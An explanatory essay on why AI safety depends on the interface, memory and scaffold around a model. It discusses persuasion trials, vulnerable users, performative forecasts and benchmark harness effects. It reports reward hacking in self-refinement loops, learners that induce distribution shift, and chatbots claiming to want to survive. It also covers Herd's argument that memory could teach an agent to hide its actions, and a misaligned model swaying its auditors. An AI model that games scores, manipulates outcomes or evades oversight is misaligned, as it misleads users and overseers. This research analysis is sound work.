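PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* reports an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, argued more persuasively when it had a little personal information about its opponent. The same information did not help human debaters. GPT-4's advantage was clearest on topics where people already held weak opinions. A product that saves notes about its users could supply such details automatically, so testing the model alone may miss part of the effect.

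How much a shift of 14 points matters depends partly on how long it lasts and how many people can be reached. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants again, between about four and ten months after the conversations. The effects had shrunk substantially for humans and AI alike, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. A campaign in the last week before a vote wouldn't need the effect to last, but it would need people to spend a quarter of an hour in conversation, and most voters, unlike the study's participants, wouldn't be paid to do that. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

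The experiments also measured capability rather than propensity, since the researchers told the models to persuade. They show what an operator could do by using a model to promote a cause, or what a model could do if it somehow had a cause of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned model could sway the people who audit it. That seems worth taking seriously, although an auditor with logs and time to check claims is in a much better position than a volunteer reading 37 claims in 14 minutes.

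### Vulnerable readers

Some people talk to chatbots while they are delusional, suicidal or very lonely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so the estimates correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (Australian Psychological Society, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*).

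These numbers depend heavily on how OpenAI detects such conversations. In an invented example, 5 users in 10,000 are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the others. It reports about 7.5 users in 10,000, and 40 per cent of those are false alarms. OpenAI describes the same difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease. Even clinicians who rated the model's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

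More importantly, the figures don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are in distress, and some may have come to it for that reason. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot, or with one that answered differently. Without it, some might have called a friend and others talked to nobody.

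The Decoder reports warnings from experts that chatbots can encourage emotional dependence and reinforce harmful patterns of thought, especially in people with a history of mental illness. This is plausible, since a model that agrees too readily could confirm a delusion that a friend would question. The Australian Psychological Society mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. The allegation describes a possible harm but doesn't establish that it happened, and a single case can't show how common such harm is.

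OpenAI says that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80 per cent across these areas. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 92 per cent, according to OpenAI's own automatic grading. These figures measure what the model wrote, but not whether readers were any better off, which would be the most useful thing to know.

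Much of this evidence is about models with some form of memory. ChatGPT keeps the history of a conversation, and OpenAI describes long conversations as a particularly challenging setting in which it has had to improve reliability. If a person discusses the same fear for six hours, the earlier messages remain part of the chat, and if the product also saves notes, the fear may carry over into a new conversation the next morning. OpenAI doesn't divide its figures by conversation length or use of saved memory, so nobody can tell from them how much of the problem would remain without conversation history and saved notes.

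An evaluator can still test part of this with single calls, by sending the model a transcript of two hundred messages and grading the next reply. OpenAI's own test set of long conversations serves a similar purpose, and the company reports more than 95 per cent reliability on it for its latest models. But a fixed transcript can't show how the model's earlier replies would have changed what the person wrote next. If a chatbot gradually makes a delusion worse, the harm happens through that exchange, which is already fixed when a test begins at message 201.

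A single call could also do harm, for example if somebody in crisis asks one question and gets a terrible answer. Such harm is much easier to test for, and easier to prevent, than a slow decline over weeks.

### Wrong answers that people trust

A wrong answer can do damage even when nobody is malicious or unwell. The programmer with the web shop might paste in a fix that passes her test but still lets two payments through when the server is busy.

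A simple formula separates what an evaluator can learn from the model and what depends on its users. If people rely on $N$ answers, a fraction $e$ of them are wrong, readers catch a fraction $c$ of the errors, and each remaining error costs $d$ on average, then the expected loss is

$$L=N\,e\,(1-c)\,d$$

If people rely on a million answers a day, 1 per cent are wrong, and readers catch nine errors in ten, then people act on a thousand errors a day. If readers grow more trusting and catch only eight in ten, that number doubles, although the model has not changed. A test of the bare model can estimate $e$ but gives little information about $c$ or $d$, and $N$ depends on how many customers the product has.

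The laboratory trial gives some idea of how low $c$ can be. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. Experts need the advice less, but they can use the same answers more safely because they can discard the bad ones.

Errors can also reduce harm. A model that recommends the wrong supplies to a would-be attacker wastes a week of his time, just as it would a student's. A more accurate model would help both of them more, so an evaluator can't tell from improved accuracy alone whether a model has become safer.

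### Can a model know what its answer is for?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalised this point in early 2024 in their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that most questions about the safety of AI have no answer until somebody specifies where and how people will use the model. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached, as thousands of honest emails do. The attachment makes it criminal, and the criminal has no reason to show that to the model.

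Their other examples are similar. Most questions that a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of true news stories and add the misleading context himself. In each case, nothing in the request distinguishes the bad use from the good one, so the model must help both users or refuse both.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work against phishing no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a company can review an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, while the model has to judge each request as it comes. Statelessness makes this problem worse, because a thief can split his plan into ten innocent questions and ask each in a new conversation. The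 model has no way to connect them, and the operator can do so only if someone keeps the logs.

Intelligence helps a model work out what its user is up to when the request contains clues. But a brilliant security expert who received the same deadline email by post, with no sender and no attachment, couldn't tell what it was for either. A reader who replied to the essay argued that companies that promise human-level intelligence invite people to expect a model to work out its user's intentions.

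Narayanan and Kapoor list some exceptions to the claim. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is bad legal or medical advice. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to the blanket form of the claim. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement.

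A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Let $p$ be the probability that a request with a given wording comes from someone who will misuse the answer, $h$ the harm that the answer would add, and $b$ its benefit to an honest user. Refusing is better on balance when

$$p\,h>(1-p)\,b$$

For the deadline email, suppose one request in a thousand is criminal and answering it adds a hundred times as much harm as an honest user gains. The left side is $0.1b$ and the right side is almost $b$, so the model should help. If the possible harm is ten million times the benefit, refusing is better even when only one request in a million is malicious. The model can't tell the two users apart in either case, but when the possible harm is that large, it should refuse both. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about sexual images of adults, where the model can't know whether the person consented.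 They consider a blanket refusal worthwhile for such images, but think refusing to write any email would be hard to justify.

The quantity $h$ is difficult to estimate because it counts only the harm that the model adds to what the person could do anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor call this marginal risk, and argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already readily available on the internet. The trials from 2026 partly support them. Hong and colleagues detected little benefit from models for novices in the laboratory, who had trouble with much besides finding information. But in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who had only the internet did far worse than people who also had models. Publicly available information may not help someone who doesn't know what to search for or how to understand what they find.

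OpenAI's changes to GPT-5 also support O'Keefe. When the company ran old and new versions on the same difficult conversations, the replies differed greatly, so at least for people in distress, some of the safety depends on the model's weights. This makes sense because a person who writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts has given the model much of the context it needs, whereas a phisher hides that context.

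At the other extreme, a very narrow interface prevents a model from helping with complicated plans and rules out most persuasion, but it doesn't prevent misplaced trust. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that looks at a picture and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Nobody will learn to make a weapon from it, however intelligent the model is. But if a system with only two outputs labelled mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous", one wrong answer could kill a mushroom picker who relied on it.

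A restricted interface is usually much wider than that, since the model can write pages of free text. The routes to harm differ in how good the evidence is and in what they need from the interface:

| Route | Strength of the evidence | Interface features it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Help for someone who intends harm | Fairly strong for written and computer-based biology problems, in small groups; uncertain for laboratory work | A single call can help. Chat history makes it easier to work through problems, but the user can supply the memory himself. |
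| Persuasion | Strong for immediate changes of opinion and small donations; the effects shrink within months | Chat history, and long, fast replies. Personal information may help but isn't necessary. |
| Damage to a vulnerable reader | Good evidence that many users are in distress; weak evidence on how often a chatbot causes or worsens it | A single bad reply could be enough. Slow harm needs a long conversation, and saved memory may add to it. |
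| Wrong advice or code | Clear evidence that models make errors that novices struggle to catch; little measurement of the resulting harm | A single call, and a reader who acts on the answer. |

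## Does a model without memory stay without memory in use?

People and programs may save a stateless model's output. If some of that output enters a later call, the system as a whole has a memory, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Anyone who promises that a model has no memory therefore has to control where its output goes, which often no single person can do.

### How earlier output returns

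| Route | How the text gets back | Who would have to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Resent conversation | The chat program sends the history with each new message | The program's operator, and also users, who can paste old answers back in |
| Saved notes | The model writes a note, and software adds it to a later input | The developer of the scaffold |
| User profile | Software summarises a person's past chats and adds the summary to new ones | The company that runs the product, or the user if there is a setting |
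| Shared files | One call changes a file that another call reads | Whoever gives the model access to the files |
| Retrieval | A search finds a document that the model wrote | Whoever decides which documents the search covers |
| Published text | A later model finds the text online or trains on it | Nobody alone: the people who post it, the sites that host it and the later model's developer all play a part |

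Saved notes and user profiles are meant to serve as memory, so an evaluator can find the code that handles them and switch it off. Shared files are harder to switch off because they have other uses. Suppose the owner of the web shop lets an agent edit the payment code, and the agent adds a comment that the lock on order numbers must stay. A month later, the model reads the comment in a fresh call and leaves the lock alone. Switching off saved notes wouldn't have prevented this. The owner would have to stop the agent from editing files, which is most of what she wanted it for, or have somebody review every comment.

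A model's text can end up in a company's documents even if the model can't edit them, because employees can paste it in. A clerk might copy a model's summary of the refund policy into the staff handbook. If the summary is wrong and a search later retrieves that page for the model, the model reads its own mistake as company policy. This is easiest to prevent when the clerk saves the page, since he still knows that the summary came from a model.

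Published text can take years to return to a model, which may not be the one that wrote it. The first model's operator can't take back what its users have posted. The later model's developer can filter the training data and test the result, but no test of the first model would reveal the problem. Researchers have also argued that a model's outputs can carry information between calls that are supposed to be separate.

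### Drift after testing

Evaluators often test a model before it has accumulated any notes. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that the results may no longer hold once it has. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do, and alignment is the match between a system's aims and what people want from it.) The situation can be written as

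$$y_t=M(x_t,m_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=U(m_t,x_t,y_t)$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_t$ is the new input to call number $t$, $m_t$ is the saved text, $y_t$ is the output and $U$ is the software that updates the saved text. A test before release tells an evaluator about $M$ with $m$ empty. After a thousand calls $M$ is the same, but $m$ may contain a great deal.

Seth Herd argues that an agent that learned on the job would be worth much more commercially than a stateless model. He compares the stateless model to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but would never learn which two fields on a form people tend to swap. Herd lists three ways to build an agent that learns, all of which existed in some form when he wrote. Software can summarise the work so far and keep the summary in the context window,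 it can store text and retrieve whatever seems relevant, or a developer can fine-tune the weights on what the agent has learned.

Herd then argues that developers would struggle to separate useful memories from dangerous ones. An agent might save a harmless note about which folder the reports go in, but it might also learn how to hide its actions, or conclude that some AI systems are people. Its instruction to avoid harming people would then cover those systems too, even though the instruction itself had not changed. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after realising that meat comes from killing animals. The child may have cared about animals all along, but the new fact changed what caring about them required.

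The evidence for this is thin, and Herd calls it anecdotal. He cites reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly because of ChatGPT's saved memories, and of long conversations between models that ended in "radicalized" statements. He had not reproduced these reports, and in April 2025 he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. He proposed giving an agent an existing memory system, letting it work in a text-based virtual world and checking whether its beliefs and values change. This experiment is easier to run now that ordinary products include models that write notes for their own later use.

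No commenter on Herd's post argued that drift can't happen. Gwern came closest to objecting, and doubted that ChatGPT's memory did very much. Gwern saw some drawbacks to the feature and no clear large benefit. Users had noticed that ChatGPT recalled a fact from another session either fully or not at all, which Gwern took as a sign that software was retrieving pieces of old chats and adding a written summary of the user. Another commenter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, thought it very unlikely that OpenAI was fine-tuning the model for each user, because that would tie each user to particular machines.

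Retrieved snippets that barely improve a model's work may also barely change its values. But one sentence about who counts as a person could affect many later decisions without making the model any better at its job.

Raphael Roche, another commenter, had the opposite experience. ChatGPT seemed to him more intelligent and closer to his own values as its memory file filled up. He added that the user can edit or clear the file, but that the model writes most of it. One user's impression can't show whether the model's conduct had changed or only its manner towards him. A commenter called plex went further than Herd and predicted that most current alignment work will fail with future systems. Herd replied that a learning agent still has a language model at its centre, so work on that model remains useful but probably doesn't cover everything.

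The size of that gap depends on where the memory is stored. If it is in a text file, an evaluator can copy the file after a thousand calls, add it to the model's input and repeat the original safety test. An operator who dislikes the result can delete the file to restore the tested model. If a developer instead stores the memory in the weights by fine-tuning, $M$ itself changes, and the evaluator has a new model to test.

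### Output as the next input

A model's behaviour can also change within a few minutes if software feeds its answers back to it. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The two copies repeated this five times. Human readers then scored every version by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier drafts.

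With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above those of the human readers, who by the last round thought the essays were getting worse. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure. It usually happens in training, but here the weights were fixed and only the text in the context window changed.

Pan and colleagues also gave the essays to the same model one at a time, with no history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. An evaluator who tested GPT-3.5 as a judge only in single calls would therefore have missed the inflated scores. They appeared clearly only when the author and the judge had been given the same number of earlier drafts. When one had been given more than the other, the gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues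 suspect that two copies of one model with the same history make the same mistakes, so the author drifts towards essays that the judge scores too highly.

Another team, whose lead author is also named Pan, ran a similar loop on tweets in the same year. The tweets became more toxic as the model rewrote them to get more engagement, although the reactions came from simulated readers. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. GPT-4 already showed the effect less than GPT-3.5 did, and human scores for its later essays were rising. The experiments show that a loop can produce a fault that doesn't appear in single calls, but not how often current models have it.

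### Forecasts that change the outcome

Under a restricted interface the model doesn't choose its next input, but it can still change that input if people act on its answers. Suppose a forecaster publicly announces the probability $p$ that a bank will fail. If the announcement is below one half, customers stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money, and it fails with probability 0.98:

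$$f(p)=\begin{cases}0.10 & \text{if } p<0.5\\ 0.98 & \text{if } p\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

Both 0.10 and 0.98 are self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once the forecaster has announced it. A common way to score forecasts is by squared error, where an outcome counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The expected squared error of an announcement is

$$(p-f(p))^2+f(p)\,(1-f(p))$$

The first term is the penalty for announcing the wrong probability, and it is zero for both self-consistent forecasts. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the probability is right, which is $0.10\times0.90=0.09$ for the low forecast and $0.98\times0.02=0.0196$ for the high one. A lower score is better, so a process that picks announcements for accuracy will pick 0.98. Across a hundred such banks, that choice would cause about 88 more failures than announcing 0.10.

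The forecaster needs no memory or tools to start a bank run. Its track record wouldn't reveal the problem, since about 98 per cent of the banks it gave a 98 per cent chance of failing really would fail. Limiting its output to "likely" or "unlikely" to fail wouldn't help, because the word "likely" is enough to start the run.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of problem its name in machine learning. Its example is a lender that charges high interest to customers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Lenders usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on new data. Suppose 5 per cent of a group would default if the lender predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the true rate. If the model first predicts 5 per cent, 7.5 per cent default. Retraining raises the prediction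 to 7.5 per cent, which raises the true rate to 8.75 per cent. With further retraining, both approach 10 per cent.

At 10 per cent, retraining no longer changes the model, so it is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches such a point if the measure of error is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the true rate, the predictions would keep climbing with each retraining. A stable model can still have bad effects, and in this example the lender's model is accurate but defaults have doubled.

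Economists knew of this difficulty long before. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern thought it made economic forecasting impossible, since any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Other economists answered that a self-consistent forecast must exist as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The bank example has a jump but still has two self-consistent forecasts. If a frightening forecast led the government to rescue the bank, and a calm one led it to do nothing, there might be no self-consistent forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that well-calibrated forecasts that influence their own outcomes can always be found efficiently, but are not always desirable.

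### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what she believes, provided her forecast can't affect the outcome. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that when forecasts can affect outcomes, for every strictly proper rule there are situations where only one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better.

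For example, suppose that when the forecast probability of a bank failing is $p$, the true probability is $f(p)=0.3+0.5p$. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.24. But if the forecaster announces that failure is certain, the true probability rises to 0.8 and the expected error is $0.2^2+0.8\times0.2=0.20$. The best-scoring forecast is therefore both false and harmful. In simulations of random situations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecasts were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

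With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a designer can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as she likes. Such a rule must penalise errors near some probabilities enormously more than errors near others, so a model trained with it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. The rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to the truth. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits that can catch a misreport and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in that setting.

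### When training rewards influence

These results concern forecasts that maximise the score. Whether a real model will make such forecasts depends on its training. A model trained only on text written before it existed can't have changed that text, so its training doesn't reward it for influencing events. It may still announce 0.98 by mistake and cause a bank run, but nothing in that training favours the mistake because of its effect.

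Training a model on outcomes that its forecasts influenced can reward it for that influence, depending on the training method. Suppose a developer nudges each forecast towards the outcome that followed it. If the forecasts start at 0.3, about one bank in ten fails and the forecasts move towards 0.10. If they start at 0.6, nearly all the banks fail and the forecasts move towards 0.98. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this method leads to self-consistent forecasts but doesn't select the ones that score best. Some forms of reinforcement learning, however, try different forecasts and reinforce those with the best total score. In the bank example, they would reinforce 0.98 wherever the forecasts started.

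Selection can have the same effect even when the basic training method does not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a simple task. A learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners did learn to do it, although the measure of error was the same.

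The researchers tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had made, which worked in the simple tests but not in a simulation of news recommendation. A company that publishes forecasts from several models and keeps the one with the best record could make the same mistake, even if it trained each model only on old text. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the developer chose the model as well as what data the model was trained on.

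### Forecasts for a world where nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the reward for influence. In their counterfactual oracle, software occasionally hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time people read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward whatever happens. Its reward is

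$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity it predicts, $S$ is a proper scoring rule, and $I_E$ is 1 if the software hides the answer and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer can't affect $F$, so the best answer is the expected value of $F$ when nobody has read it. If the bank would fail with probability 0.10 without any announcement, a hidden forecast of 0.10 has an expected squared error of 0.09, and a hidden forecast of 0.98 has one of about 0.86. The advantage of causing a bank run disappears.

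The design has several drawbacks. Some answers must stay unread, even if somebody urgently needs them. When an answer is hidden, the user can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had acted on the second one's reply. Learning is also slow, because only hidden answers provide feedback. If the software hides one answer in a hundred, ten thousand questions provide feedback on only a hundred answers.

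Software must also be able to score the answers without human help, and the scoring must be secure against manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the software hides the answer.

A forecast can be wrong because people's reactions to it change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, in a setup where publishing a forecast affected the profit. A company that would have made 6 without a published forecast made 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

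This last drawback can be an advantage when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that they can prove wrong by acting on them. It also describes a variant in which the software hides answers only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so users would still get every real answer.

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to cause a bank run, but it can still cause one. If a weaker bank would fail with probability 0.6 if no prediction were published, the oracle's answer will be 0.6. In the example, publishing that answer raises the probability to 0.98, so somebody has to decide whether to publish it.

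## How much does the scaffold change what a model can do?

When the programmer moved her model from a single call to an agent, its weights stayed the same, but it could now run her code. Researchers measure the effect of such a change by giving one model the same tasks under two or more scaffolds. *MedicalHarness* (2026) makes this comparison on medical tasks, holding the model version, context window, time limit and random seeds fixed. Any difference in the scores then comes from the scaffold or from chance. Chance matters because an agent often solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next.

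The measured effects range from nothing to about eighty percentage points. Some of the largest come from memory.

### Memory in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) describe them in *ARC-AGI-3* as turn-based environments that a player has to explore to work out the goal. The games come without instructions, so the model has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. After each action, it receives the new picture as text, along with the current level number. Each game has several levels, so what a player learns early on is useful later.

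The score, called relative human action efficiency, compares the model's play with a human baseline, so it depends on efficiency as well as success. A model that finishes a level after hundreds of pointless moves scores less than one that finishes it about as quickly as a person. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Although people can solve all the games, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones.

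ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's flagship model on games that the foundation doesn't publish. It ran the model under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's service also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grew too long, the service condensed it instead of cutting off the beginning, which developers call compaction. Developers can set how much a model reasons before it answers, and ARC Prize tested six settings:

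| Reasoning effort | Standard: score (cost) | Provider Adapter: score (cost) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

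Raising the effort setting from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work the game out again from its notes, which it does better with more effort. A model that keeps its reasoning has to work the game out only once.

This would also explain why the Standard harness cost more at every setting. It cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning as with maximum reasoning, presumably because a confused model makes many more moves. In the games and settings where both harnesses led to a solution, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

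The bottom row of the table is harder to interpret. With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. If the model wrote no hidden reasoning at the no-reasoning setting, the 61-point gap would have to come from the better handling of long conversations, since there was no hidden reasoning to keep. Separating the effects of the two features would require running the games with each one alone.

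The Provider Adapter only gave Astra more of its own earlier work, without adding facts about the games or any new skill. Astra's weights were therefore already sufficient to score nearly 100 per cent, but the Standard harness prevented it from doing so.

The Standard harness also gives the model some memory. According to ARC Prize, Astra developed a shorthand for its notes, which recorded the positions of the controls, the rules it had worked out and the order of planned moves. The 62.7 per cent is therefore a score achieved with notes, and it would probably be lower without them.

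### Which score measures the model?

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent on the unpublished games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. OpenAI looked at Sol's attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history was longer than 175,000 characters. Sol had a list of its recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

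OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score rose to 38.3 per cent, with only about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that a benchmark score always reflects the settings as well as the model. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A test that removes that reasoning therefore measures the model under conditions few customers will encounter.

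ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach for every company to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Its co-founder François Chollet rules out any harness built for this benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, as long as the settings and costs are reported, although he admits that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but still holds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its visible notes.

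Much of the confusion came from comparing scores across harnesses. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9 per cent in the same row as Sol's 7.8 per cent, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. TNW admits in the same article that its earlier coverage had made the same mistake.

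The Decoder's comparison between Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a different flaw. It compares Sol's 38.3 per cent on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent on the unpublished games, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Under the official harness, Sol scored nearly twice as high on the public games as on the unpublished ones, so these figures don't show which model is better.

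The Standard score is better for comparing how well different models manage with the same small set of features. It isn't perfectly neutral, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when software discards that reasoning. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to what people could do with Astra, since any developer can switch on the same features. It would be a mistake to base a model's risk assessment on the lower score when its customers use the settings that produce the higher one.

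### How much do tools add?

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Developers often report two scores for the same model, one without tools and one with them. Testing without tools is close to testing through a restricted interface, since the model has to answer each question from its own knowledge and reasoning.

The page *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which are 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with them. The tools included web search, web page retrieval and code execution. The model could also process up to three million tokens, with compaction along the way. The bare model therefore reached about 88 per cent of the full system's score.

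Tools made more difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists the company's own results as 42.7 per cent without tools and 60.0 per cent with them. A model that knows less may gain more from looking things up, but the two models also used different tools, so this comparison is weak evidence for that.

A model that can search the web may find answers to this test on websites that discuss it. Anthropic blocked known sites of this kind and used another model to check for copied answers. The check can miss some, as Anthropic later found three more for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, although correcting for them lowered its score only from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent.

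These exam questions also favour the bare model, because each one is supposed to contain everything an expert needs. In the web shop, the model could not deduce the contents of a file that the programmer forgot to paste in. A small benefit from tools on exam questions is therefore a poor guide to how much they help with work that depends on facts outside the question.

A scaffold that lets a model run code can also let it make its own tools. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which it could write and execute programs while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then another for combat and a third to predict how the guards would move. It also checked the predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no such help. However, the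 model wrote those tools itself, and the scaffold supplied only a place to run code.

### Different ways to organise the same work

A scaffold can also change the order in which a model works. For example, it may make the model write a plan before acting, or use several copies of the model to check one another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three such designs in a pre-registered experiment, meaning Starace published his predictions before collecting the data.

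GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels and had five models attempt each question three times under each scaffold. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, a model alternates between thinking and acting. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plays three roles: dividing up the task, doing the work and checking it. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without tools, and a new call to the model then carries it out.

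These are the results for the harder of the two levels, in per cent, without the runs that a software fault ruined:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Largest gap | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 1 |
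| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 4 |

The 28-point gap for Opus is the largest in the experiment, but its size depends on how one counts the failed runs. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without an error. All the failures were with Anthropic's models, and most came from a fault in how the software handled failed attempts to open web pages, which mainly affected the two planning scaffolds. If every failed run counts as a wrong answer, the gap for Opus shrinks to 14 points. That is probably too harsh, since Opus might have answered many of those questions correctly. But leaving the failed runs out may be too generous, since questions that need a troublesome web page could be harder.

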